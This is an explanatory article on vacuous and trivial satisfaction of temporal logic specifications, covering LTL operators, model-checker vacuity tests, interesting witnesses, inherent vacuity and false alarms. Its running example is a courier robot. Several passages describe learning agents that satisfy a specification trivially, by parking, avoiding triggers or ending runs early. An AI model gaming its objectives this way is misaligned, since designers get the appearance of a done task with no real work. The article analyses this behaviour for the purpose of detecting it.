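# Vacuous and trivial satisfaction of temporal logic task specifications

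## What does it mean to satisfy a temporal formula without doing the task?

Temporal logics are formal languages for statements about what happens over time. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed the best-known one, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 as a way of checking that programs behave correctly. An engineer who wants every print job to come out, or two trains never to occupy the same stretch of track, can write the requirement as a short formula. A model checker takes the formula and a model of the system and determines whether every behaviour of the model makes the formula true. A synthesis tool builds a controller from the formula. More recently, researchers have also used such formulas as objectives in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) explains that this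 is attractive because the designer can state the task directly instead of balancing numerical rewards and penalties by hand.

A temporal formula can be true for a reason its author did not intend. The standard example, which appears in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* and in most of the literature since, is the requirement that a grant eventually follows every request. A system that never receives a request satisfies this requirement even if it never issues a grant.

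### Traces and operators

LTL models a run of a system as a series of steps. At each step, some propositions (basic statements such as "the door is open") are true and the rest are false. A trace lists the set of true propositions at each step of one run, for example {open}, {open, alarm}, {}, and so on. Ordinary LTL is defined over infinite traces, and a variant called LTLf is defined over finite ones. Four operators relate what is true at different steps.

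| Formula | Name | True at a given step if | Everyday reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | always | p holds at that step and at every later one | "The smoke alarm always has power." |
| F p | eventually | p holds at that step or at some later one | "The plumber will turn up eventually." |
| X p | next | p holds one step later | "The light turns green next." |
| p U q | until | q holds then or later, and p holds at every step before it does | "Keep stirring until the sauce thickens." |

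F includes the present moment, so "eventually a plumber is in the kitchen" is already true if one is there now. The formula p U q requires q to hold eventually, so stirring forever a sauce that never thickens violates "stir until the sauce thickens".

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write three standard control exercises as temporal formulas. Balancing a pole on a moving cart is G up, and driving a car to the top of a hill is F goal. Swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is F G up, which combines the two operators to mean "eventually, always up". They class G up as a safety formula (something always holds) and F goal as a guarantee (something eventually happens). A machine that does nothing will fail F goal unless it starts at the goal. Whether it fails a safety formula depends on its environment. It fails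 G up because an unattended pole falls over, but it satisfies a formula that requires a car never to hit anyone, because an unattended car stays still.

### Why a conditional duty can hold for free

Many requirements are conditional. A lift, for example, only has to come when somebody calls it. LTL expresses this with a response formula, G(trigger → F response). G(request → F grant) means that at every step, if there is a request, a grant comes then or later. Here the request is the trigger, or antecedent.

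The arrow is the material implication of classical logic, whose truth depends on nothing but the truth of its two sides.

| request | F grant | request → F grant |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The implication is false only when there is a request and no grant follows. It is therefore equivalent to "no request, or a grant eventually". Ball and Kupferman use this form in *Vacuity in Testing*, where their version of the formula is G(¬req ∨ F ack).

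The infinite trace {}, {}, {}, … contains no requests, so the left side of the implication is false and the implication is true at every step. G requires only that the implication hold at every step, so the formula is true, and we never have to check for grants. The same trace also satisfies G(request → G ¬grant), which forbids any grant from the moment of a request onward. Because the trace satisfies both the duty and its opposite, it is no evidence that the machine would ever grant a request.

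A conditional requirement has to count as satisfied when its condition is absent, because the alternative is worse. If an implication were false whenever its left side was false, G(request → F grant) would fail at the first step without a request, and a lift could satisfy the formula only if somebody called it at every step.

### From one trace to a policy

A learning agent acts in an environment that involves chance, so we ask how likely it is to satisfy the formula. The usual model of such an environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next states for each state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may choose at random, and it may depend on what has happened so far. Yang and colleagues point out that the best policy for an LTL formula in general needs that memory.

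A labelling function L connects this world to the logic by listing the propositions that are true in each state. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, stresses that a formula can refer to things in the process only through these labels. For example, a formula cannot forbid dents unless a label marks dented parcels.

Running a policy π produces a sequence of states w, and the labels turn w into a trace L(w). The satisfaction probability is the chance that this trace makes the formula φ true:

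$$P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi) = \Pr_{w \sim \pi}\big(L(w) \models \varphi\big)$$

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". Jothimurugan and colleagues define training on a specification as searching for a policy that maximizes this number.

In an example from their tutorial, an agent chooses between two actions at the start. One leads to the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. The other leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves on to the goal with some small probability at each step. For the formula "eventually reach the goal", the first action scores 0.5. The second scores 1, even if the probability of moving on is one in a million, because the chance of being stuck in the waiting state forever is zero. The score doesn't reflect how long the agent took or what it did to make the formula true, because each run counts only as true or false.

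### A courier robot

An invented example will make this concrete, and it will return throughout. A courier robot works in an office building. It starts each run at a dock, parcels wait for it in a mail room, and people walk about in the corridors. Its designer wants it to take the parcels to their recipients without running into anybody, and writes two clauses:

G(pickup → F deliver) ∧ G ¬collision

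Here are four things the robot might do. After the steps shown, nothing further happens.

| Behaviour | Trace | G(pickup → F deliver) | G ¬collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries one parcel | {}, {pickup}, {}, {deliver}, {}, … | true | true |
| Loses the parcel | {}, {pickup}, {}, {}, {}, … | false | true |
| Hits somebody on the way | {}, {pickup}, {collision}, {deliver}, {}, … | true | false |
| Never leaves the dock | {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, … | true | true |

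The parked robot satisfies both clauses. It never collides with anyone because it never moves, and it never has to deliver anything because it never picks anything up. In effect it follows a stricter rule, G ¬pickup ("never pick up a parcel"), and any trace that satisfies this rule also satisfies the response formula. Parking is also the safest policy, because it satisfies the specification with probability 1, while a working robot with even a slight chance of a collision satisfies it with probability below 1.

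Jothimurugan and colleagues specify a warehouse robot's task with a formula similar to the courier's, which requires the robot to eventually reach the target and always avoid obstacles. A parked robot violates this formula because the requirement to reach the target is unconditional. That suits a robot with one box to move, but a courier with an unconditional duty to deliver would violate it on any day without post.

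Parking is one of several ways to satisfy a formula without doing the task. A machine can avoid the trigger, as a courier would if it patrolled the corridors all day and never entered the mail room. It can stay inactive, which is enough when every clause forbids something and the environment does not force an idle machine into a violation. It can also end the run early, if the run can end. On a finite trace, G and F range only over the steps that took place, so a courier that switches itself off before its first pickup has triggered no obligations.

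The parked courier avoids the trigger by being inactive, which makes the two easy to run together. Bacchiani's own running example separates them. It is set in FrozenLake, a standard grid world in which an agent must reach a goal square without falling into a hole. One square carries the label act, and the specification adds that whoever steps on it must later visit a square labelled reset:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

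Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses act and then visits reset, so the agent triggers the reset requirement and meets it. The other avoids act. Both have a satisfaction probability of 1 and earn the same ordinary task reward. On the second path, the agent still completes the main task, but the reset clause plays no part in what it does.

### Vacuous and trivial are different complaints

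Vacuous and trivial satisfaction are different. Satisfaction is vacuous if the formula would still hold after replacing some part of it with the value, true or false, that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. For the parked courier, replacing deliver with "false" reduces the response formula to G ¬pickup, which the robot still satisfies because it never picks anything up. Satisfaction is trivial if the machine did not do the work the designer intended, whether or not a vacuity test detects it.

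The parked robot satisfies the formula both vacuously and trivially, but either can happen without the other, as the courier example shows.

No designer would complain about a courier robot that alternates forever between {pickup} and {deliver}. But suppose we replace pickup in the formula with its most demanding value, here "true", so that a delivery is owed at every step whether or not the robot holds a parcel. The formula becomes G F deliver, "at every point another delivery is still to come", and the courier satisfies that too. The pickup condition made no difference, so the satisfaction is vacuous by the definition, although it is not trivial.

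The courier in the table carries one parcel and then stops for good. Replacing deliver with "false" makes the formula fail on this run, because it then forbids any pickup and the robot made one. Replacing pickup with "true" also makes it fail, because it then requires deliveries without end and the robot made only one. Both parts therefore matter, and the satisfaction is not vacuous. But if forty parcels were waiting in the mail room, the robot has left thirty-nine of them there. Rearranging the formula's parts would not fix this, because none of them is a proposition for a waiting parcel.

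Vacuity is a relation between a formula and a behaviour, and a program can check it. Triviality also depends on what the designer wanted, which may not be written down anywhere. This is a known problem in automatic synthesis, where, according to the abstract of *Synthesizing Non Vacuous Systems*, specifications are often incomplete and the tool may therefore produce a system different from the one its designer meant.

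### One trace, one system, every system

So far, "satisfies" has mostly described a single trace. A system satisfies an LTL formula when every trace it can produce satisfies it, and a vacuous pass means something different for a system than for a single trace.

Ball and Kupferman distinguish weak from strong vacuity in software testing. Vacuity is weak if some part of the specification made no difference on any run in a test suite. Either the system has a deeper problem or the testers need more tests. Vacuity is strong if that part makes no difference on any run the system could produce, which suggests that some behaviour expected by whoever wrote the specification cannot happen. Somebody who watches the courier during a week when no post arrives will see only vacuous traces and learn very little about the robot. If no possible day leads to a pickup, the robot may be unable to fit through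 the mail-room door, for example.

A formula may be satisfied vacuously because of the environment rather than the system. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) discusses a request-and-acknowledgment rule where the environment controls the requests. If the environment never makes a request, any system satisfies the rule, including a broken one.

A stochastic policy can do the task on some runs and not on others. For example, a courier might toss a coin each morning, carry a parcel on heads and stay at the dock on tails. Half its traces satisfy the response formula vacuously. A vacuity check on the whole system still passes, because the traces with a pickup violate G ¬pickup and so show that the delivery clause matters. For a trained policy, it is more useful to know how often a clause mattered, which a yes-or-no result for the whole system does not show.

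Some formulas are satisfied by every possible system. G(pickup → F pickup) is one, because F counts the present moment, so every pickup immediately meets the requirement. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues study a less obvious defect, in which some systems violate the formula but every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Their example is G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant). A grant must follow whether or not the system is busy, so the formula is equivalent to G F grant and the mention of busy has no effect. They prove that a formula has this defect exactly when some stricter mutation of it is equivalent to the original, so a program can look for the defect before any system exists.

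The courier's response formula would pass such an inspection, because the robot that carries one parcel satisfies it non-vacuously. We can detect that the parked robot satisfies it vacuously only by examining the formula together with the robot's behaviour.

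## How does a model checker find a vacuous pass?

A model checker finds a vacuous pass by running its check again on a stricter formula. If the system passes that too, some part of the original formula made no difference to the result. The second check is useful because a successful check alone shows the engineer little.

### A failure comes with a trace and a pass does not

A model checker examines a model, which is usually a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. For hardware, the model combines the design with an environment that represents whatever the design connects to. For example, if the design is an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared bus, then the environment is those devices. The formula G(request → F grant) then requires that one particular device eventually gets the bus whenever it requests access.

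The tool looks for a run that breaks the formula. It starts by negating it:

F(request ∧ G ¬grant)

In a violating run, a request occurs at some step and no grant occurs from then on. The tool searches the model for such a run. Because the model has finitely many states, if any violating run exists, there is also one that consists of a finite opening followed by a loop that repeats forever. The tool can print this run, called a counterexample, in full. The engineer might see the device request the bus at the third step while a neighbour holds it throughout the loop, and would know that the arbiter can starve a device.

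If the search finds no run that violates the specification, the tool reports a pass. A pass is a strong result because it covers every run of the model, but this also means there is no particular run to print. The tool therefore gives the same report for an arbiter that serves every request and for a model in which no request ever occurs.

Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) list the cases in which a model checker gives the engineer no trace for a claim in CTL, a branching-time logic that can make claims about some runs or all runs. The checker returns no trace for a true claim about all runs or a false claim about some run, because there is no run to show. It also returns none for claims that mix the two. Gurfinkel and Chechik recommend checking for vacuity every time the model checker is used, and call this essential when it returns no trace.

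### Antecedent failure and the 20% figure

Hardware engineers met the problem early because much of a hardware specification is conditional. Beatty and Bryant (1994), in *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology*, verified an existing 16-bit microprocessor, using a circuit extracted from the fabricated layout. They needed little more than a symbolic simulator, whereas earlier microprocessor verifications had required an automatic theorem prover. A symbolic simulator runs a circuit on variables instead of particular ones and zeros, so it covers many inputs at once. A processor specification consists largely of statements such as "if the registers hold these values and this instruction arrives, the result is that". If a mistake makes the "if" part describe a situation that cannot arise, the statement is true of any circuit.

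This is called antecedent failure, which Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, who worked on formal verification at IBM, credit to Beatty and Bryant. In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), the IBM researchers used the observation to define vacuity and test for it automatically. They published an extended version in 2001. They reported that typically about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design.

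Nearly everyone who writes about vacuity repeats that number, which Beer and colleagues offered as a summary of their experience at one company, not as a survey result. It describes first runs, when the environment model is still rough. An engineer who wants to exclude a nonsensical input, such as a request during a reset, can easily write a constraint so broad that it excludes all requests, and every formula triggered by a request then passes. The number also includes only the vacuity that their test could detect, which was a narrower kind than later tests detect. It does not indicate how often a synthesis tool or a learning agent would produce a vacuous solution, because nobody had selected those circuits for their ability to satisfy the formulas. The figure does show that competent engineers wrote specifications that passed for the wrong reason often enough for IBM's verification group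 to build a test for it.

Beer and colleagues also said that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. But *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites later reports that engineers do not consider every vacuity a problem.

### The replacement test, step by step

The test for a vacuous pass begins after the formula has passed. The tool, or less often the engineer, replaces one part of the formula with true or false, whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the model checker again.

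The part's polarity determines whether that value is true or false. A part has positive polarity if making it true at more steps can never turn the formula from true to false, and negative polarity if doing so can never turn the formula from false to true. In the arbiter's formula, grant is positive because extra grants can only help satisfy the formula, and request is negative because extra requests add obligations.

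A program can determine polarity from the formula's syntax alone. It counts the negations that a part sits under, and counts the left side of an arrow as one negation because request → F grant is the same as ¬request ∨ F grant. Polarity is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. The operators G, F, X and U do not change the count. In G((request ∧ ¬cancel) → F grant), for example, cancel sits under its own negation and on the left of the arrow, so its count is two and its polarity is positive. This agrees with common sense, because the arbiter has to grant fewer requests when devices cancel more often.

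Write φ[ψ ← χ] for the formula φ with χ in place of the part ψ. If ψ is positive, then for any χ at all

$$\varphi[\psi \leftarrow \text{false}] \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi[\psi \leftarrow \chi] \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi[\psi \leftarrow \text{true}]$$

and if ψ is negative, the two ends change places. The formula on the left is the strictest of the whole family. A system that satisfies it would satisfy the formula with anything in that position, so a single extra check settles what would otherwise take infinitely many.

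For G(request → F grant), the model checker makes the same two replacements as for the courier's response formula. Grant is positive, so the checker replaces it with false. This gives G(request → F false), which reduces to G ¬request because F false can never hold. Request is negative, so the checker replaces it with true. This gives G(true → F grant), which reduces to G F grant.

The model checker now runs on both. There are four possible outcomes, each of which describes a different arbiter.

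| G ¬request | G F grant | What the runs look like |
|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | The device never asks, and on some run the grants stop or never start. |
| fails | passes | The device asks on some run, but on every run grants keep coming whether it asks or not. |
| passes | passes | The device never asks, and grants keep coming anyway. |
| fails | fails | On some run the device asks and gets the bus, and on some run the grants stop. |

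If G ¬request passes, the vacuous pass is an antecedent failure. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, name three possible sources of a vacuous pass: the model, its environment, or the property itself. Here, a fault in the design may block the request before it arrives, or the environment may be too tightly constrained to ever issue one. The formula may also name a wire that an earlier version of the circuit used but the current one leaves unconnected.

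If G F grant passes, the arbiter keeps issuing grants whether or not there are requests. It may hand out the bus in fixed turns, in which case nothing is wrong and the design simply does more than the formula requires. Or the request line may have no effect on the arbiter's decisions when it should. The original formula can't distinguish these cases because it allows grants that nobody requested. An engineer who wants to rule out such grants has to add a clause that forbids them.

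### Checking every part of the formula

The IBM test covered a restricted class of branching-time formulas and replaced only one chosen part of each. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi removed both limits in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. Under their definition, a part ψ affects a formula φ in a system if replacing ψ with something else could change whether the system satisfies φ. A system satisfies φ vacuously if it satisfies φ and some part of φ does not affect it.

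This definition is stronger because it covers all the parts. Suppose the arbiter may also turn a device away, and the formula allows for that:

G(request → F(grant ∨ reject))

An arbiter that rejects every request satisfies G(request → F(grant ∨ reject)), even though its purpose is to grant requests. Replacing all of "grant ∨ reject" with false gives G ¬request, which fails because requests occur, so a test that stopped there would report no vacuity. Replacing only grant with false gives G(request → F reject), which passes and shows that the arbiter satisfies the original formula without granting anything.

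The formula has seven subformulas, including the single propositions and the whole formula, but only the atomic propositions request, grant and reject need checking. By the ordering of strictness above, replacing a larger subformula with its most demanding value is at least as strict as replacing any proposition inside it, because replacing the proposition is only one of many ways to change the larger subformula. So if the system passes with the larger subformula replaced, it also passes with the proposition replaced. Any vacuity higher up in the formula therefore also appears at one of its atomic propositions, and the checker can stop if it finds none there.

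The atomic checks are enough to determine whether a pass is vacuous, but they do not always identify the cause. If both G(request → F reject) and G(request → F grant) pass, there may be no requests, or the arbiter may reject each request at first and grant it later, so that either response alone would have been sufficient. Checking the larger subformula distinguishes the two cases, because G ¬request passes only if there are no requests.

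All this relies on each proposition having a single polarity, which is automatic if it occurs only once. A proposition that occurs twice can have both. Consider the requirement that an alarm, once it sounds, keeps sounding:

G(alarm → X alarm)

In G(alarm → X alarm), the left alarm has negative polarity and the right one has positive polarity, so the test must replace each separately. Replacing the left alarm with true gives G X alarm, which means the alarm sounds at every step after the first. Replacing the right one with false gives G ¬alarm, which means it never sounds. Replacing both with the same constant gives G(true → X true) or G(false → X false). Every system satisfies both formulas, so the test would wrongly conclude that alarm doesn't affect whether the original formula holds. Replacing all occurrences together requires more than the two constants, and Gurfinkel and Chechik count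 it among the later extensions of the field, several of which introduced competing definitions of vacuity.

### Interesting witnesses

When a stricter formula fails, the model checker does what it does with any failure and prints a counterexample. For G ¬request, this has to be a run with a request in it, for instance:

{}, {request}, {}, {grant}, {}, {}, …

The run belongs to the model, and the engineer already knows that every run of the model satisfies the original formula. So this run satisfies G(request → F grant) but violates the stricter version, which means that the grant was needed on it. The counterexample to the stricter formula is therefore an interesting witness for the original one, and the tool needs no new machinery to produce it. The engineer can now read a concrete run for a pass, as she already could for a failure. She may notice problems that don't count as vacuity, such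 as a grant that came four hundred cycles after the request, or one that came only because the circuit was restarting.

A witness can be "interesting" in the technical sense even if nothing happens on it. The run above is a witness for grant. A witness for request is a counterexample to G F grant, which is a run on which the grants eventually stop, such as the empty trace {}, {}, {}, …. The request condition matters on that trace because without it the arbiter would have to keep issuing grants forever. An engineer who wants to see the duty arise and the system carry it out needs the witness for the right-hand side of the arrow. In the courier robot's formula, that is the witness for deliver. A parked robot has no such witness, which the test shows when G ¬pickup passes.

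It is also possible to ask for one trace on which both parts matter. The tool checks the two stricter formulas joined by "or":

(G ¬request) ∨ (G F grant)

A counterexample must violate both sides, so it contains a request and its grants eventually stop. The trace printed above qualifies, and so does the run in which the courier carries one parcel and then stops for good. Some systems have no such trace even though each part has a witness. One example is an arbiter whose device either stays silent forever, so there are no grants, or keeps requesting the bus and gets it each time. The silent run is a witness for request and the busy run is a witness for grant, but no run is a witness for both.

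For LTL, a witness is always a single trace, because a system violates an LTL formula only if one of its traces does. Refuting a branching-time formula can take more than one trace. An example is the claim "either the light is green after every possible next step, or the door is open after every possible next step". Refuting it can take two different next steps, one where the light is not green and another where the door is shut, and no single run contains both. Kupferman and Vardi studied how to generate single-trace witnesses and counterexamples for branching-time formulas, since a single trace is much easier to read than a tree of possibilities.

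### What the extra checks cost

Each replacement requires one more run of the model checker, on a formula no longer than the original, so a formula with n occurrences of propositions needs at most n extra runs. For example, G(request → F grant) needs two, one for request and one for grant.

How this compares with the original check depends on the logic. The standard algorithm for CTL takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula, so checking every occurrence as well makes the cost grow with the square of the formula's length. For LTL, the standard algorithm is already exponential in the length of the formula:

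$$\text{time} \approx |M| \cdot 2^{O(|\varphi|)}$$

where |M| is the size of the model and |φ| is the length of the formula. Multiplying this by n hardly changes the picture. In both cases, the extra cost comes from the formula, which is short, and the dependence on the size of the model stays linear. That is fortunate, because the model is what usually makes verification slow: an arbiter with a hundred one-bit registers has up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, and its specification may fit on one line.

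The extra runs are also often easier than the first. To check G(request → F grant), the tool has to look for an endless loop without a grant, whereas to check G ¬request it only has to find out whether the model can reach a state with a request. The tool can also stop searching as soon as it finds a counterexample. If the formula is not vacuous, every extra check ends in a counterexample, so non-vacuous specifications may be the quickest to test.

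These arguments about worst cases and typical cases do not establish that the full inspection is worth an engineer's time. Purandare and Somenzi complained in 2002 that Kupferman and Vardi had advocated a closer examination of formulas than the IBM group had, but had not addressed whether it was practical or useful. How much computation the inspection takes also depends on the definition of vacuity. Ben-David and colleagues point out that some later definitions need algorithms of high complexity, so an engineer may wait a long time for a list of vacuous passes that do not interest her.

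## Which vacuous passes are real problems, and which trivial ones does the test miss?

Some vacuous passes are harmless, and the test misses some passes by idle machines. The IBM group said that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem, but it tested only selected parts of a formula. When later researchers extended the test to every part, it also reported passes that engineers didn't consider faults.

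### False alarms

The standard example of a false alarm is a traffic light, from *Finding Environment Guarantees* (Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel, 2007). The requirement is G(car → F green), which means that whenever a car trips the sensor, the light eventually turns green. Many lights run through a fixed cycle, so they satisfy G F green. Replacing car with true therefore leaves the formula true, and the test reports a vacuous pass even though every driver gets a green light.

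The engineer could replace the requirement with G F green, but she has reasons to keep it. A company may use one set of requirements for many kinds of traffic light, including those that respond to a sensor. Chechik and colleagues add that getting everyone to agree on a property takes a lot of effort, so it often stays fixed for a whole project and even across releases. On their account, a report like this one shows that the formula could be simpler, not that the system satisfies it trivially.

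Ben-David and Kupferman warn in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* (2013) that designers who receive too many false alarms may ignore vacuity reports altogether, and so miss real problems. For this reason, some tools report only particular kinds of vacuity.

Ben-David and colleagues propose reporting only what they call temporal antecedent failure. This is a pass in which no run of the model ever completes the trigger, where the trigger may be a sequence of events spread over several steps. Suppose the courier robot has to deliver a parcel if it picks one up and scans the label at the next step:

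G((pickup ∧ X scan) → X F deliver)

If the scanner always needs two steps to start, the robot picks up parcels and scans labels, but never scans directly after a pickup. The trigger is therefore never complete, and the robot never has to make a delivery. The fixed-cycle traffic light doesn't have this problem, because cars do arrive.

Detecting temporal antecedent failure takes little extra computation because the model checker already does most of the necessary computation when it checks the formula. It first translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run step by step and tracks how much of the trigger has occurred. It then explores the reachable combinations of model state and automaton state. If none of them has a completed trigger, the duty never arises, and the tool can report this without checking a second formula. In experiments by Ben-David and colleagues,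 detecting these failures and their causes added a negligible amount to the total runtime.

They also say that, in their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem. That is plausible for circuits, where the trigger is often an input that should eventually arrive, but less plausible for rules about emergencies. If the courier's specification includes G(collision → F alarm), a robot that never hits anyone never triggers the rule, which is what its designer wants.

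Ben-David and Kupferman prefer to keep all the reports and rank them. They imagine a random run in which a fair coin decides whether each proposition is true at each step, and ask how likely the stricter formula is to hold on it. The chance that no request occurs in the first n steps is

$$\Pr(\text{no request in } n \text{ steps}) = 2^{-n}$$

which tends to zero, so G ¬request has probability 0. G F grant has probability 1, because a random run contains grants without end. The lower the probability, the more surprising it is that the system satisfies the stricter formula, and the higher the report ranks. Calculating the exact probability is hard in general, so they also give a quick estimate that a program can read off the formula's syntax.

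Chechik and colleagues look instead for cases where the environment alone makes the formula true. They delete the rules that govern the component under test, let its variables take any values, and check the formula again. If it still passes, the result doesn't depend on the component. They applied this to a published model of TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. One property forbade an immediate switch from climbing faster to descending faster. It passed even without the logic of the aircraft that was supposed to obey it, as did two of the other three properties. They concluded that the model had been simplified too far. An ordinary vacuity check flagged the fourth property even though it did depend on the component.

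The table shows the result of applying each method to four vacuous passes. In the second, the arbiter rejects every request, which passes because the formula allows either a grant or a rejection.

| Vacuous pass | Temporal antecedent failure? | Rank by probability | Due to the environment alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device ever makes a request | yes | highest | yes |
| The arbiter rejects every request | no | lowest | no |
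| The traffic light runs on a fixed cycle | no | lowest | no |
| The courier never leaves the dock | yes | highest | no |

All three methods treat the rejecting arbiter and the fixed-cycle light alike, although the arbiter is useless and the light works. The arbiter ranks lowest because its stricter formula, G(request → F reject), holds on almost every random run. To tell the two systems apart, the engineer has to know that a rejection is a poor substitute for a grant, whereas a green light does its job even if no one requested it. The last row matters for machines that choose their own behaviour. The parked courier's own behaviour keeps its trigger from occurring, so checking the environment for faults reveals nothing wrong.

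### Propositions that occur more than once

The replacement test also needs a definition of what it means for part of a formula to make no difference. This is simple when a proposition has a single polarity, but an engineer can easily write a formula in which it does not. To make sure that requests occur, for example, she might write

G(request → F grant) ∧ F request

Extra requests make the first clause harder to satisfy and the second easier. *Regular Vacuity* (2005) describes this pattern as common and notes that industrial specification languages have operators, such as exclusive or, under which even a single occurrence has no fixed polarity.

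Replacing the occurrences of a subformula one at a time can give the wrong answer. G(alarm → alarm) is true of every system, so the alarm doesn't affect whether it holds. But replacing the left occurrence with true gives G alarm, and replacing the right one with false gives G ¬alarm. Both fail if the alarm sounds on some steps and is silent on others, so the test wrongly reports that the alarm matters.

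Armoni, Fix and colleagues, in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (2003), solve this by replacing all the occurrences together with a new proposition x, whose value may change arbitrarily from step to step. The part ψ makes no difference if the system satisfies

$$\forall x.\ \varphi[\psi \leftarrow x]$$

that is, if the formula holds on every run however x varies along it. G(x → x) always holds, so the alarm makes no difference to G(alarm → alarm). G(x → X x) fails when x is true at one step and false at the next, so the alarm does matter to G(alarm → X alarm), the formula for which replacing both occurrences with the same constant gave the wrong answer. They call this definition trace vacuity. To check it, the tool adds one freely changing variable to the model and runs as usual. For parts with a single polarity, the result agrees with the older test.

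The older definition allowed only replacements that could be written as a formula, so its results depended on details unrelated to the property. For example, G(alarm → X alarm) passes in a model that contains only an alarm, which sounds at every step. The future is the same from every step, so every LTL formula about this model is either true at every step or false at every step. Replacing alarm with either kind of formula keeps the whole formula true, so the pass is vacuous by the older definition. If the model also contains an unrelated lamp that flickers, the lamp is a permitted replacement and G(lamp → X lamp) fails. The pass is then no longer vacuous, although nothing about the alarm has changed.

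Extending the logic can have the same effect. With an operator that refers to the previous step, we can write "there was no previous step", which is true only at the start. Replacing alarm with this makes the formula fail even without the lamp. Trace vacuity gives the same result in all these cases, because x could vary freely from the beginning.

Gurfinkel and Chechik found that trace vacuity has a similar weakness in branching-time logics. Consider (AX p) ∨ (AX ¬p), which means that p is either true in every next state or false in every next state. If the system has only one possible next state, the formula holds whatever replaces p. Splitting that state into two identical copies doesn't change the system's behavior, but the replacement can now be true in one copy and false in the other, so the formula can fail and p makes a difference. Gurfinkel and Chechik therefore require the formula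 to hold under every replacement in every model that behaves identically to the original. For LTL, their definition coincides with trace vacuity. For CTL, it can take exponential time to check, although ordinary model checking is enough for formulas that only make claims about all runs.

This work did not produce an agreed definition. In *Semantic Vacuity*, Petric Maretic, Torabi Dasthi and Basin (2015) object that under the existing definitions, rewriting a formula in an equivalent form can change whether a system satisfies it vacuously. They propose a definition meant to remove this dependence on wording, and they report that a program can check it efficiently on real examples. These disputes matter little for an ordinary response formula, whose trigger and response each occur once, because the main definitions agree there.

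### Faults in the specification itself

Some formulas, such as G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant), are vacuous in every system that satisfies them. Fisman and colleagues call this inherent vacuity. The fault is in the specification, so replacing the system cannot fix it.

They considered two definitions. Under the first, one particular part of the formula must be useless in every system that satisfies it. Under the second, every such system must have some useless part, but the part may differ from system to system. They prove that the two are equivalent, although the second sounds weaker. If the first definition fails, then each part matters in some system that satisfies the formula. These systems can be combined into one that can start as any of them. The combined system satisfies the formula, and every part matters on at least one of its runs, so it satisfies the formula non-vacuously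 and the second definition fails too.

The proof depends on systems having more than one possible run. On a single run, p ∨ q is always vacuous even though neither proposition is useless in general, because whichever one is true at the start makes the other unnecessary.

Checking an LTL formula for inherent vacuity takes at most polynomial space, as does checking whether any run can satisfy the formula. The vacuity check needs no model, so it suits synthesis, where the engineer writes only the specification.

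Requirements can also make one another vacuous. *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) gives the example of a button that must activate an assistance function within ten seconds if somebody holds it for more than five. A second requirement is that nobody ever holds the button for more than three seconds. A system can satisfy both, so a consistency check passes, but the first requirement never has any effect. Post and colleagues checked more than 200 requirements from ten components of automotive projects at Bosch. They found vacuity in one component and none in eight, and the tenth was too complex for their tool.

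Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, reached a different result for specifications written for synthesis: they found that vacuities were common in benchmarks from the literature. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the system and allows efficient synthesis. Their tool also isolates a core of the specification that causes each vacuity, and removing the vacuous elements sometimes made synthesis much faster.

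The two results are not directly comparable. Post and colleagues count a requirement as vacuous only if the other requirements make its last part or last time limit unnecessary. Two identical copies of a useful requirement would not count, because a shortened version would still be stricter than either copy. Some of the vacuities that Maoz and Shalom found may be harmless redundancy like this, so "common" does not describe the rate of mistakes.

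### Idle machines that pass non-vacuously

The opposite error, missing a trivial pass, is more serious for a machine that can choose to do nothing. It occurs with the courier's other clause, G ¬collision, taken on its own. Collision has negative polarity, so the test replaces it with true, which gives G ¬true, a formula no trace satisfies. The parked robot satisfies the original clause but not this stricter one, so its pass is non-vacuous under the standard definition.

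Like the parked robot, every robot that never collides with anyone passes non-vacuously, because no system can pass the stricter check. The test therefore can't distinguish a robot that delivers forty parcels a day from one with a flat battery. If the engineer asks for an interesting witness, the tool may print the parked robot's own run, {}, {}, {}, …, since every run violates an unsatisfiable formula. Adding more prohibitions of the same form, such as G ¬trespass or G ¬overload, doesn't help, because replacing any of the forbidden events with true makes the whole specification unsatisfiable.

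The wording of a prohibition can change this. Suppose the designer writes that the robot must never move while it is near a person:

| Formula | Replacement | Stricter formula | Does the parked robot satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬collision | collision ← true | G ¬true | no |
| G ¬(moving ∧ near) | near ← true | G ¬moving | yes |
| G(pickup → F deliver) | deliver ← false | G ¬pickup | yes |

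The test flags the parked robot under the second formula and passes it under the first, although both formulas are meant to keep people safe and the robot behaves identically. The second formula contains a proposition for movement, so one of its stricter versions forbids all movement. The first contains nothing that distinguishes a careful robot from a stationary one. The replacement test detects parts of a formula that don't affect the result, so it exposes an inactive machine only when the inactivity keeps some part of the formula from affecting the result.

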